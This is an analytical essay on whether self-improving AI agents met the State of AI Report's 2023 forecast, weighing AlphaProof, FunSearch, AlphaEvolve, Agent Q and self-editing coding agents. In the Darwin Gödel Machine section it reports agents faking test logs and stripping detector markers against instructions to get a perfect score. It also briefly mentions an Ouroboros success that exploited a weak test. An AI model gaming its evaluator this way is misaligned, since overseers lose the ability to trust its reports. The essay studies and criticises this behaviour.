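# The State of AI Report's 2023 forecast that self-improving AI agents would crush the state of the art

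## What did the forecast say, and why was it graded a miss?

Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report* is a free annual survey of artificial intelligence, published as a long slide deck with chapters on research, industry, politics and safety. The first edition came out in June 2018 and the ninth on 8 October 2026. Its editor, Nathan Benaich, is the founder and only general partner of Air Street Capital, which invests in young AI companies (Kahn, 2024). The authors hold stakes in some of the companies in the deck and disclose this on a slide near the end. Each deck ends with about ten forecasts for the next twelve months, which the authors grade in the following year's deck as YES, NO or, with a tilde, partly right.

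Benaich's *State of AI Report 2023*, the sixth edition, appeared on 12 October 2023. Othmane Sebbouh, Corina Gurau and Alex Chalmers helped him with it. Ian Hogarth had stepped back to work on the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, as Benaich explained in Air Street Press' *Welcome to the State of AI Report* (2023). Part of the research chapter covered language models that had begun to operate software tools, and the third of the report's ten forecasts extended that trend. It read "Self-improving AI agents crush SOTA in a complex environment", and gave "AAA game, tool use, science" as examples. SOTA, or state of the art, is the best known result on a task at a given time, and a AAA game is a big-budget commercial video game.

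On 10 October 2024, Benaich and Chalmers (2024), in *State of AI Report*, marked the forecast NO with a one-line explanation: "Not yet, despite promising work on open-endedness, including strong game performance." Open-endedness is a system's ability to keep producing things that are both new and learnable to an observer, and the 2024 deck included a slide on research into it. Benaich and Chalmers did not specify which part of the forecast had failed. Perhaps no agent had really improved itself, or one had but the margin was too small. The online scorecard, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), gives the same explanation without the mention of strong game performance.

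### Four conditions, one of them fixed

For the forecast to come true, a self-improving agent had to beat the previous best by a decisive margin, in a complex environment, before the deadline. Of these four conditions, only the deadline is clear. According to the list's heading, the predictions were "for the next 12 months", so the forecast window runs from 12 October 2023 to 10 October 2024, when the grades came out, two days short of a full year.

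The other three conditions have no such reference point. Benaich's *State of AI Report* (2023) opens with two slides of definitions, from "artificial intelligence" to "transformer". They define an AI agent as "an AI-powered system that can take actions in an environment", such as a language model that has a set of tools and must choose among them. The slides expand the abbreviation SOTA in passing, but have no entry for "self-improving", "crush" or "complex environment".

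The examples in the bracket make the forecast even harder to check because they are different kinds of thing. A video game is an environment, while tool use is something an agent does in almost any environment, from a web browser to a laboratory. Science is a field of work. Particular scientific problems have a best known result that a machine could beat, but science as a whole does not. Anyone checking the forecast had to choose a task first, and that choice could determine whether the forecast counted as correct.

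Other forecasts in the same list were much easier to check, because anyone could look up the result. One was that some group would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. Another was that an AI-generated song would enter the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100 or Spotify's Top Hits of 2024.

### Four kinds of self-improvement

A self-improving agent here means one whose own activity makes it perform better later. A model that improves only because its makers bought more data or chips does not qualify. Four quite different mechanisms fit this definition, and a system can qualify under one but not another.

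The simplest way for an agent to improve itself is to save the skills that worked while keeping the same language model. Voyager, an agent built on GPT-4 that plays Minecraft, writes a small program for each task. If the program works, Voyager adds it to a library for use in later tasks. GPT-4 itself doesn't change, so deleting the library would erase the improvement.

Retraining a model on its own output is a deeper form of self-improvement because it changes the model's internal parameters. RoboCat, a Google DeepMind system for controlling robot arms, starts on a new task with a few demonstrations that a person gives by remote control. Engineers fine-tune the model on these demonstrations, have it practice the task, and add the data it generates to the next round of training.

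An agent can also rewrite its own code. Around the language model of any agent sits a scaffold: the code, prompts, tools and memory that turn a text predictor into something that acts. An agent that can program can edit its scaffold. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, gave an agent basic coding tools and let it do exactly that. Its score on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software problems, rose from 17% to 53%. (The result came after the forecast window closed, so it serves here only to show the mechanism.)

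In the fourth kind, the agent works on the next model, so its successor benefits. Schmid, in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that changes programs, scores the results automatically and keeps the best ones. It achieved a 23% speed-up in a kernel (a small routine for heavy computation) that Google uses to train its Gemini models. This fourth kind comes closest to what people mean by recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and the improved AI is then better at making the next improvement. A faster kernel alone doesn't qualify, because it reduces the cost of training without necessarily making the resulting model better at finding the next speed-up.

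It seems fairest to count all four kinds of self-improvement, and to say each time which one a system shows, because Benaich and Chalmers did not keep to a narrow sense when they graded the forecast a year later. They filed under self-improvement a method that lets language models learn new skills for multi-player games, and they named open-endedness as the promising near miss. Benaich may have meant something narrower in the 2023 deck. Its slides twice connect self-improvement with retraining, once for Google research in which language models got better by training on their own outputs, and once for RoboCat. Voyager appears under a different heading, "Open-ended learning with LLMs". If that distinction were deliberate, only retraining would count.

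### How large a margin is "crush"?

The deck also offers some evidence of what Benaich means by "crush". He titled the slide on GPT-4 "GPT-4 is out and it crushes every other LLM, and many humans". Underneath, he reported that GPT-4 was the best model across the board, that it could do some tasks its predecessor, GPT-3.5, could not, and that it scored 90% on the Uniform Bar Exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored 10%. On a set of questions designed to trip models up, it was factually correct 40% more often than the best earlier ChatGPT model. Used this way, "crush" means to lead the field clearly on many tests at once. That is a high standard, but a strong new generation of models might meet it every couple of years.

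Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, set a higher bar when he turned the forecast into a question on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events and the price of a bet serves as the crowd's estimate of the event's probability. In the rules of *Will Self-improving AI agents crush SOTA in a complex environment*, he took "crush" to mean a large advance in capability or skill. He wrote that "the new best chess or go program" would not count, but that AlphaGo or AlphaZero would have. AlphaGo is the DeepMind program that defeated one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Its successor, AlphaZero, reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, so it also fits the forecast's first condition well.

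The two readings can lead to opposite grades for the same system. An agent that doubles the previous best score on one benchmark might well have crushed the state of the art in the sense Benaich used for GPT-4, but would probably fall short of the standard set by AlphaZero. The GPT-4 slide is better evidence of what the forecaster meant, since it comes from the same deck. However, a slide title is a weak basis for a definition, and Mowshowitz wrote his reading down as a rule before the grades came out, which counts in its favor.

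Under his other rules, the market would resolve YES if the 2024 report called the forecast true and cited a reasonable example, and NO if the report called it false or if he found every example unreasonable. If no report appeared by the end of 2024, he would judge the forecast himself. Traders were therefore betting partly on what agents would do and partly on how Benaich would grade his own forecast. At one point after mid-June 2024, while the market was still open, the price was 42%, which may reflect doubt about which results would count as much as doubt about what agents would achieve.

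At least one trader found the question unclear, writing that it stood at about 40% "because no one knows what it means". The trader asked how broadly to interpret tool use and whether science meant all of science. Mowshowitz did not clarify, and the trader sold their entire position.

The forecast was worded loosely enough for traders to propose quite different results as candidates. One was a paper in which a small Llama model, using the kind of tree search used in Go programs, reached 96.7% on a set of school mathematics problems. The trader who posted it soon withdrew it after finding a mistake in the paper. Another was a training method that lifted a small Mistral model past GPT-4 at using software tools. In a third, researchers generated 8 million formal mathematical statements with proofs and fine-tuned a DeepSeek model on them. The model then solved 46.3% of the problems on a standard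 test with 64 attempts each, compared with 23.0% for GPT-4 and 41.0% for an earlier specialist method based on tree search. That certainly crushed GPT-4's score, but the gain over the earlier method was about five points.

### How far to trust the grade

The State of AI Report grades its own predictions. According to its accuracy page (2026), every prediction has "a named event, a threshold, a deadline", the next edition marks it as a hit, a partial or a miss with a one-line reason, and nobody edits the original wording after publication. Forecast 3 has a deadline but no threshold, and "crush" is arguably too vague to count as a named event.

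The 2023 forecasts were graded as 5 hits, 2 partials and 3 misses. Across all editions, up to the grades in the 2026 report, 69 forecasts have produced 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. That is 48% counting only full hits, or 57% with half credit for partials. Forecast 3 was a miss in research, a category where the report's forecasts have done better than average. In a July 2026 breakdown, research forecasts scored 63% with half credit, behind industry at 75% but far ahead of geopolitics and investment, both at 38%.

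Some of the hits are questionable. The tenth forecast of 2023 said that a large AI company "acquires" a maker of inference chips, which run models once they have been trained. In the 2024 deck the same forecast reads "acquires or builds" and is marked YES. The explanation cites reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI was raising money for such a venture, and the chips that Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were already designing for themselves, but no acquisition. The State of AI Report now acknowledges the change in a note on its scorecard, but the change is hard to reconcile with the promise never to edit the wording. On the original wording the forecast looks like a miss, which would reduce the 2023 results to 4 hits, 2 partials and 4 misses.

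The song forecast also got a YES, based on a track from the year before and another that reached number 27 in Germany. The State of AI Report gave different grades to two forecasts it marked "not yet". The forecast that a generative AI media company would face an investigation over the US election got a partial, with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time." Forecast 3 got a NO.

These lapses mostly favor the forecasters, so the NO deserves some weight. Given the "strong game performance" and the lack of a definition, Benaich and Chalmers could easily have awarded themselves a partial, but they didn't. Outsiders also found the grading of the next year's set strict. In *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* (2025), Mowshowitz called the report's score of 5 out of 10 "tough but fair" and relayed AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that it could have claimed 7 or 8. Neither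 was writing about the 2023 set, whose wording was altered, so their praise applies only partly to it.

The report's authors attribute most of their misses to timing. Air Street Press' *The State of AI Report 2024* (2024), which announced that year's edition, says they over-estimated how quickly some research would prove out and did better on industry and policy. Their accuracy page gives two examples. A 2018 forecast about chips and the US-China trade war missed its deadline but came true by 2022, and they say events later overtook the forecast of a $1 billion training run. The timing explanation is easy to test in such cases because the predicted event is clear and anyone can look up when it happened. It is harder to test for forecast 3 because "not yet" implies an event that could still arrive, and without a definition of that event, two people can look at the same agent and disagree about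 whether it has.

In 2026, the authors made a forecast about self-improving agents that is much easier to grade. They predicted that in 2027 an agent would halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, with no upgrade to the underlying model.

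## Did any system meet the forecast by October 2024?

Voyager, the Minecraft agent with a library of saved skills, already existed when Benaich made the 2023 forecast. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) had introduced it that May. Minecraft has no set goal, and players gather materials and turn them into better and better tools.

Voyager receives a text description of its surroundings instead of images and acts by running short JavaScript programs. GPT-4 proposes a task based on the agent's inventory, location, and past successes and failures, then writes a program to carry it out in the game. Error messages and game feedback, such as a note that the agent needs two more planks to make a stick, go into the next prompt, and GPT-4 tries again. A second instance of GPT-4 serves as the evaluator, the part of a system that scores attempts and decides which to keep. If it classifies the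 task as complete, Voyager saves the program and a description of it in the skill library. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to another task. For each new task, Voyager retrieves the five most relevant programs from the library, so GPT-4 can build harder skills out of easier ones.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the agents Wang and colleagues compared it with, and traveled 2.3 times as far. It made its first wooden tool 15.3 times faster, its first stone tool 8.5 times faster and its first iron tool 6.4 times faster. It was the only agent to make a diamond tool, and it did so in only one of three runs.

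Wang and colleagues described these results as a gain over the prior state of the art. No language-model agent worked in Minecraft without changes, so they adapted three built by others for text tasks. ReAct alternates written reasoning with actions, Reflexion adds reflection on past mistakes, and AutoGPT splits a goal into subgoals. ReAct and Reflexion never made even a wooden tool, so the speed-ups compare Voyager only with AutoGPT. AutoGPT averaged 92 rounds to make one, with a spread of 72. Wang and colleagues left out agents that play from the screen image, because Voyager uses a programming interface and doesn't have to interpret images or steer.

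The researchers also removed or replaced parts of Voyager one at a time. With tasks in random order, the agent found 93% fewer items. Without the evaluator, it found 73% fewer. It found 5.7 times as many items with GPT-4 writing the code as with GPT-3.5. Without the skill library, progress leveled off in the later stages.

Voyager builds on its own past work mainly through its library, so the library matters most for the forecast, but its measured effect was fairly modest. Without it, the agent took 7 rounds instead of 6 to make a wooden tool, 9 instead of 11 to make a stone one and 29 instead of 21 to make an iron one, and it never made a diamond one. On four unfamiliar tasks in a new world, the full agent succeeded every time, averaging 18 to 21 rounds per task. Without the library, it failed one attempt in twelve and averaged 26 to 36 rounds. Most of Voyager's lead over the other agents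 seems to have come from how well it chose tasks and checked its results, and from GPT-4's ability to write code.

Voyager appeared five months before the forecast, which is enough to rule it out. Benaich had included it in the 2023 deck, so he was presumably predicting something that went further. Voyager would also fail if only retraining counted as self-improvement, since GPT-4's weights never changed. Benaich also left open how well results from systems like Voyager would generalize. Meeting the forecast required a newer system with a bigger or broader result, and four systems from within the forecast window come closest.

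### Strategist and FunSearch

The "strong game performance" in the verdict probably refers to *Strategist* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2024). The verdict names no system, but the 2024 deck describes a method for learning new skills in multi-player games, and *Strategist* presents such a method. Light, Cai and colleagues tested it on the Game of Pure Strategy, a card game in which two players bid at the same time, and Avalon, in which players with secret identities argue over which of them are evil.

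At Strategist's upper level, a language model writes strategies. A strategy for moves is a small Python function that estimates each player's chances from a given position, while a strategy for conversation is a worksheet of questions that the agent answers before it speaks. At the lower level, tree search looks several moves ahead and uses the function to choose a move. The ten best strategies play one another in a round-robin, and the language model proposes changes based on the results. Strategist keeps these changes in a queue and scores each by how much it helped, so a change that worked for one strategy can be tried on another. Like Voyager, it stores what it learns outside the model.

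Strategist beat four other ways of having a language model revise its own strategies, but its lead in Avalon was small, with an average win rate of 59% against 55% for the runner-up. It won 52.5% of games against an agent using ReAct, with an error of 2.5 points, and 61.1% against ReCon, an agent built for games of hidden identity. It also beat two systems modeled on AlphaGo and DeepRole, a specialist Avalon program, but Light and colleagues limited all the methods to the same few hundred practice games or fewer. Reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error, usually needs far more, and they found that it improved with more data. The result is good evidence that Strategist learns from little experience, but weaker evidence of which method would be strongest with more practice.

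Ten people also played 30 games of Avalon, with one person and five Strategist agents in each game. The humans won 36.7% of the time and Strategist 33.3%, a difference well within the margin of error. Light and colleagues list a higher win rate than human players among their contributions, but in their table the humans' rate is higher. Strategist was a self-improving agent and it arrived in time, but it didn't crush the state of the art, and neither game is close to a AAA title.

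FunSearch, the forerunner of AlphaEvolve, has a better claim to a new record. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes the system, which pairs a language model with a program that scores its suggestions. A person writes the scoring program and a skeleton of the solution, leaving one crucial function open. FunSearch gives the model two of the better versions of that function, and the model writes a third. FunSearch then runs the new version, stores it if it works and repeats the process about a million times. To avoid getting stuck, it keeps several separate populations of programs, and every four hours it replaces the worse half of the populations with copies of programs from the better half.

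FunSearch's best-known result concerns the cap set problem. The goal is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions along each of *n* axes, with no three in a line (lines may wrap around the edges). Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before, in 4 of 140 runs.

FunSearch also improved a bound on how fast cap sets grow as the number of dimensions increases. This growth is measured by the capacity, which is the upper limit of *c*ₙ^(1/*n*), where *c*ₙ is the size of the largest cap set in *n* dimensions. FunSearch first raised the known lower bound on the capacity from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program, noticed a symmetry in it and restricted the search to symmetric solutions, which raised the bound to 2.2202. Romera-Paredes and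 colleagues call this the largest improvement in 20 years. Most of the improvement came after the researchers restricted the search, and in total it closed less than half a percent of the gap to the best upper bound, 2.756.

FunSearch's margin was much larger in bin packing, where a program must place each item as it arrives and use as few bins as possible. On the largest test, with 100,000 items, its rule used 0.03% more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for "best fit", a standard rule. But best fit is a simple baseline that earlier computer-designed rules had already beaten in some settings, so this margin doesn't show that FunSearch crushed the state of the art.

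FunSearch set records, but it is harder to accept as a self-improving agent because its solutions improved much more than the system itself. The system does improve within a single run, since it stores earlier successes and uses them to produce better suggestions. But the published procedure doesn't carry that improvement over to the next problem, for which someone must supply a new scoring program and usually a new skeleton. The language model stays frozen throughout.

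### The booking agent

One candidate changed its own model while using a real website. In *Agent Q*, published in August 2024, Putta, Mills and colleagues at the startup MultiOn and Stanford University trained an agent to book restaurant tables on OpenTable. A booking took 13.9 steps on average. The agent had to find the restaurant, set the date and party size, enter the customer's details and complete the reservation, and sometimes the requested time was no longer available.

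The agent starts as Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. On each web page it proposes several actions, and a critic made from the same model ranks them. The agent tries out different paths, and at the end of each one GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, checks whether the booking succeeded. Every action then gets a score,

*Q* = *αQ̃* + (1 − *α*)*Q̂*,

where *Q̃* is the share of attempts through that action that ended in success, *Q̂* comes from the critic's ranking, and *α* sets the balance between them. Where two actions on the same page have clearly different scores, the pair becomes a training example, and training makes the model more likely to choose the better one.

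The untrained model completed 18.6% of bookings. After a day of collecting data and training, it completed 81.7%. When it could also search through different paths during the test, it completed 95.4%. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model for much of that year, completed 62.6% without special training.

The simplest step, one round of training on 600 successful attempts, raised the model's score from 18.6% to 67.2%, already higher than GPT-4o's. The more elaborate method added another 14.5 points. GPT-4o therefore looks like a low standard, since a weaker model passed it after one round of training. Putta and colleagues also created the test themselves, so there was no established record to beat.

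They got weaker results on WebShop, an existing test in a simulated online store, where they started from a different model. That model found the right product 28.6% of the time. Search alone raised this to 48.4%, and adding self-improvement training raised it only about two points more, to 50.5%. The average person scored 50.0%.

The 95.4% also relied on search, which works by trying actions and backing up, and on a live site some actions, such as payments and messages, are hard to undo. Putta and colleagues acknowledge this and say it limits where the agent can safely operate. They also kept the critic, which guided the search, frozen, so it did not learn. Still, the agent improved greatly through its own practice, and "tool use" was one of the forecast's examples.

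### AlphaProof at the Mathematical Olympiad

AlphaProof came closest to meeting the forecast. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) announced the result on 25 July, eleven weeks before the forecast window closed. The Olympiad is the leading contest for school-age mathematicians and has six problems worth seven points each. AlphaProof solved three, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

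*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) later described the method in full. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Its neural network takes what remains to be proved as input, suggests next steps and estimates how hard the rest will be. A tree search follows the most promising lines of proof. Each step lowers the score by one point, which favors short proofs.

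The network first learned from code, mathematical text and human-written proofs. The main phase required far more problems than people had ever written in Lean, so a version of Gemini translated about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements. Many translations changed the meaning of the original, but this mattered little because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove them. Lean checked each attempt, and the network trained on those that succeeded. AlphaProof thus improved itself by retraining, using the same basic algorithm that AlphaZero used for board games.

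AlphaProof also kept learning during the contest. For each hard problem, it generated many variations, some simpler and some more general, and trained on them until it could solve the original. This took two to three days for each of the three problems it solved. Human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours for the whole exam.

People and other models did some of the work for AlphaProof. Experts translated the contest problems into Lean by hand. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini 1.5 Pro generated hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof disproved most of the wrong ones before trying to prove the rest. AlphaProof did not solve either of the two combinatorics problems.

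The size of the advance is hard to dispute. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal who helped mark the solutions, called one of AlphaProof's constructions "well beyond what I thought was state of the art". Hubert and colleagues reported that on miniF2F, a standard set of formal problems at high-school competition level, AlphaProof solved at least 96.3%, while the best system they list from before the contest had solved 43.4%. The DeepSeek model that a trader had proposed as a candidate did only slightly better, so the lead was about 50 points either way. (AlphaProof took a corrected version of the test, which makes the comparison inexact.)

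Hubert and colleagues also showed that learning improved AlphaProof's results. Its success rate on problems it had never seen kept rising through the main training phase. AlphaProof solved 43.7% of past Olympiad problems with 12 hours of search on one of Google's AI chips. Training on variations of the problems, using up to 500 chip-days per problem, raised that to 58.3%.

### Was NO the right grade?

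All four systems met the deadline, so the verdict depends on the other three conditions.

| System | What improved | Lead over the previous best | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist | Stored strategies | Small | A card game and a game of hidden identities |
| FunSearch | Stored programs | Small on cap sets, large on bin packing | Single problems with an automatic score |
| Agent Q | The model | Large, but over an untrained rival | One live website |
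| AlphaProof | The model | Large | Competition mathematics in Lean |

The case that the forecast came true depends mostly on AlphaProof. It was an agent by the 2023 deck's own definition, it trained on its own successes, and it did something no earlier AI system had come near. It also fits Mowshowitz's stricter reading of "crush", since it applied the method of AlphaZero, one of his own examples, to a subject with unlimited possible moves. Agent Q, which used tools, adds some support because practice clearly improved it a lot over its starting point, though its margin over GPT-4o means little.

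One argument for NO is that the tasks were narrow. Booking tables on one website is narrow, and a skeptic could say the same of school-level competition problems. Hubert and colleagues note that these contests are not open-ended. But the forecast asked only for "a complex environment", and Go, where AlphaZero excelled, is narrower than mathematics. Weak baselines are a better reason to reject Strategist and Agent Q, though this objection hardly applies to AlphaProof.

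People built the training loops for these systems. They wrote FunSearch's scoring programs, chose GPT-4V as Agent Q's judge and translated the Olympiad problems for AlphaProof. A skeptic could also object, then, that none of the systems really improved *itself*. That standard is too strict for a forecast made in 2023, because AlphaZero would fail it too, since people designed its training. The objection is stronger if it is about how much the systems relied on people, because each new kind of problem needed new human work before any learning could start.

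*State of AI Report 2024* (Benaich, 2024) reported that models still struggled to plan and to simulate unfamiliar environments, and that the stronger results came from systems that could test their outputs and discard failures. All four candidates had such a check built in. If "complex environment" meant an environment without one, a NO was correct. But the forecast didn't include that requirement, and AAA games usually provide a check too, in the form of a score.

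The best defense of the grade is that little evidence was public when Benaich and Chalmers decided on it. DeepMind had published a blog post about AlphaProof but no paper, and the benchmark results and the evidence on how much the training contributed did not come out until November 2025. In October 2024, outsiders knew that the system had solved three very hard problems with days of computing and some human help, but they had to trust DeepMind about the rest.

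A partial would still have been a fairer grade than NO. AlphaProof clearly improved itself, arrived in time and beat earlier systems by a wide margin. Only its environment is in dispute, and mathematics fits reasonably well under "science". Benaich and Chalmers also gave a slide to the first AlphaGeometry, which solved 25 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems when the next best AI had solved 10, but that system did not meet the forecast because it learned from proofs generated by a symbolic engine, not from its own attempts. In explaining the NO, Benaich and Chalmers mention games and open-endedness but not mathematics, so it is unclear whether they rejected AlphaProof or never considered it for this forecast.

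## Has any system met it since?

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, in May 2025, seven months after the forecast window closed. It edits whole programs instead of a single function, and it has set more records in more fields than any of the four earlier candidates.

### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that starts with a description of the problem, a first program (usually a naive one) and an evaluator that scores programs, all supplied by a person. The system puts some of the best programs so far into a prompt, and two Gemini models propose edits. Flash, the faster model, suggests many, while Pro, the stronger one, suggests fewer but better ones. The evaluator runs and scores each edited program, a database stores the results, and the best programs go into the prompts for the next round.

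AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of single numbers. The school method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2×2 matrices that takes seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it recursively to 4×4 matrices takes 49. AlphaEvolve found its method by rewriting the optimization program that searches for such methods.

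Saving one multiplication matters because the method is recursive. A computer can cut a large matrix into a 4×4 grid of blocks, treat each block as a number, and do the same inside each block. With 48 multiplications per step, the work for *n*×*n* matrices grows as about *n*^2.792, compared with *n*^2.807 for Strassen's method.

A post on the MaplePrimes forum, *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, soon disputed that 48 was a record, citing a 1970 method by Waksman that needs only 46 multiplications. Waksman's method assumes that *ab* = *ba*, which is true of ordinary numbers but generally false of matrices, so it fails when the entries are blocks of a larger matrix. DeepMind had already acknowledged in a footnote to its paper, quoted in the programmers' discussion *New 4x4 algorithm found*, that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications exist but "cannot be applied recursively".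 This is correct, though it limits the record to recursive methods. The MaplePrimes post also lists 1,264 additions for AlphaEvolve's method before any simplification, against 318 for Strassen's, so the new method isn't necessarily faster in practice.

*A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) soon removed the need for complex numbers. The record of 48 still stood in August 2026, when Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* listed 47 as an unsolved problem. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and beat it for 14.

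DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It rediscovered the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. One of the problems is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping, and it found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions. A scheduling rule AlphaEvolve discovered recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and its faster kernel for Gemini cut the model's training time by 1%.

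### Does AlphaEvolve improve itself?

The faster kernel counts as the fourth kind of self-improvement because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, but cutting training time by 1% contributes only a little to the next Gemini model.

AlphaEvolve, like FunSearch, improves programs during a search without changing the language models that write them. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts this with methods that retrain a model on the problem at hand. DeepMind expects AlphaEvolve to get better as language models do, so most of the improvement would come from outside the search loop.

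People also do more of the work than the list of records suggests. DeepMind reported that it set up most of the mathematical experiments within hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding out which constraints and rewards would steer the system toward valid solutions. In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), mathematicians still have to design a score that reflects the intended mathematics, and then prove that a pattern found in test cases holds in general.

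Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported broader results, including quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier designs and 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants. The system also helped a neural network find workable solutions to a standard power-grid problem in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. It improved bounds for Ramsey numbers and the traveling salesman problem, and Google now uses it regularly to design its AI chips.

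Some of these margins are large, but the comparison is often with Google's own earlier system. Matrix multiplication is a better test because many strong researchers have worked for decades on the same number, the exponent *ω*, which describes how fast the work grows for very large matrices. In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the best upper bound on *ω* from 2.371339 to 2.371177. About 60% of that gain came from an optimizer the researchers designed themselves, and the rest came from AlphaEvolve's refinements to it.

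OpenAI then proved that *ω* is at most 9/4 (2.25), a drop about 750 times as large. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, turned the proof into an explicit algorithm, though one far too cumbersome to run. AlphaEvolve wasn't built to find results like OpenAI's, because it needs a program to score and OpenAI's proof didn't construct an algorithm.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

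The Darwin Gödel Machine has a much better claim to be self-improving. Jürgen Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine was a hypothetical program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove the change would help. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so the company Sakana AI and Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia replaced them with tests.

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a system that keeps an archive of coding agents. The system picks an agent, has it edit its own code, tests the new version on programming problems and adds it to the archive. Weaker agents can stay in the archive as starting points for later edits, and some led to the biggest advances. The agents gave themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, a record of failed attempts, and a routine that writes several solutions and picks the best.

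The score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which uses real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. A control version without self-improvement did far worse. The changes also helped when the researchers swapped in a different language model, so the benefit was not limited to one model.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's 50% was still well short of the state of the art. In May 2025, the month the paper came out, Anthropic reported 72.5% for Claude Opus 4 on SWE-bench Verified. Much of the gap may be due to the model, since the Darwin Gödel Machine used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the forecast included no exception for that.

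The system also cheated. Some agents wrote fake logs of tests they had never run, and later took the logs as evidence that their code worked. The researchers asked the system to reduce this behavior and scored it with a detector that relied on markers in the output. In some cases the system removed the markers, against explicit instructions, and got a perfect score. The researchers caught this because they had a record of every change. The gain on SWE-bench is more trustworthy than this episode might suggest, since it depends on whether the repaired software works, but an agent that edits its own code can learn to fool its evaluator.

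Ouroboros, released in August 2026, is the first of these agents with a claim to the top scores. It edits its own prompts, tools and core code, and a panel of language models must approve each change. One copy, named Hope, had been running for 161 days and had made 1,085 changes to itself, some prompted by users. When people noticed that it sometimes sent the same message twice, Hope found the cause and fixed it.

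In *Ouroboros*, Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026) reported a record 86.74% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 hard command-line tasks, after removing one success that had exploited a weak test. The best rival, Claude Code running Fable 5, scored 83.8%. The paper describes the 2.9-point lead as roughly two standard errors, but that counts the uncertainty in only one of the scores. Each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 points and the lead is only about 1.2 standard errors. Ouroboros also ran on a different model, Opus 5.

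Ouroboros's lead on OSWorld-Verified, a test of using a desktop computer, was 90.69% to 90.19%, or about two tasks out of 361. Its lead was larger on CL-Bench, which tests whether an agent learns over a series of tasks. It scored 0.2301 there, against 0.1960 for the same model simply given its past interactions in the prompt. On two other benchmarks, it scored slightly lower than rivals using the same model, with 58.2% to Codex's 59.4% on SWE-bench Pro and 78.2% to Claude Code's 78.8% on GAIA.

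Razzhigaev and colleagues turned self-editing off during all these tests. This sensibly kept the tested system fixed, and earlier self-edits could still have helped. But they compared Ouroboros with rival agents and not with its own first version. So although Ouroboros has the mechanism the forecast described and some top scores, there is no good evidence of how much self-editing contributed to them, if at all.

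### Games and learning on the job

In November 2025 Google DeepMind announced SIMA 2, an agent built on Gemini that plays commercial video games such as No Man's Sky using the screen image, a keyboard and a mouse. It first learns from recordings of human players. It can then practice in an unfamiliar game, with Gemini setting tasks and judging the attempts, and the results help train the next version. This is self-improvement by retraining, in the kind of environment the forecast named. SIMA 2 performed much better than the first SIMA but still fell short of human players, so it is hard to say that it crushed more than its predecessor's results.

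ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) measures something closer to learning on the job. Its 134 tasks include scientific problems, software engineering, mathematical proofs and eight games made for people. An agent works on each task for at least 12 hours. It can test its work any number of times and can also submit it to a hidden judge, which returns a score or comments. Human experts needed an average of 57.2 hours per task.

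Progress on a single task was irregular, with long plateaus and sudden jumps, but the average over all tasks closely followed a smooth curve,

*S*(*t*) = *M* / (1 + (*h*/*t*)^*β*),

where *S* is the best score so far after time *t*, *M* is the ceiling, *h* is the time needed to reach half of it, and *β* sets how steep the rise is. Fitted to the first 6.5 hours, the curve predicted the rest of the 12 hours to within about one point. Among leading models released since September 2025, the speed of this learning doubled roughly every three months.

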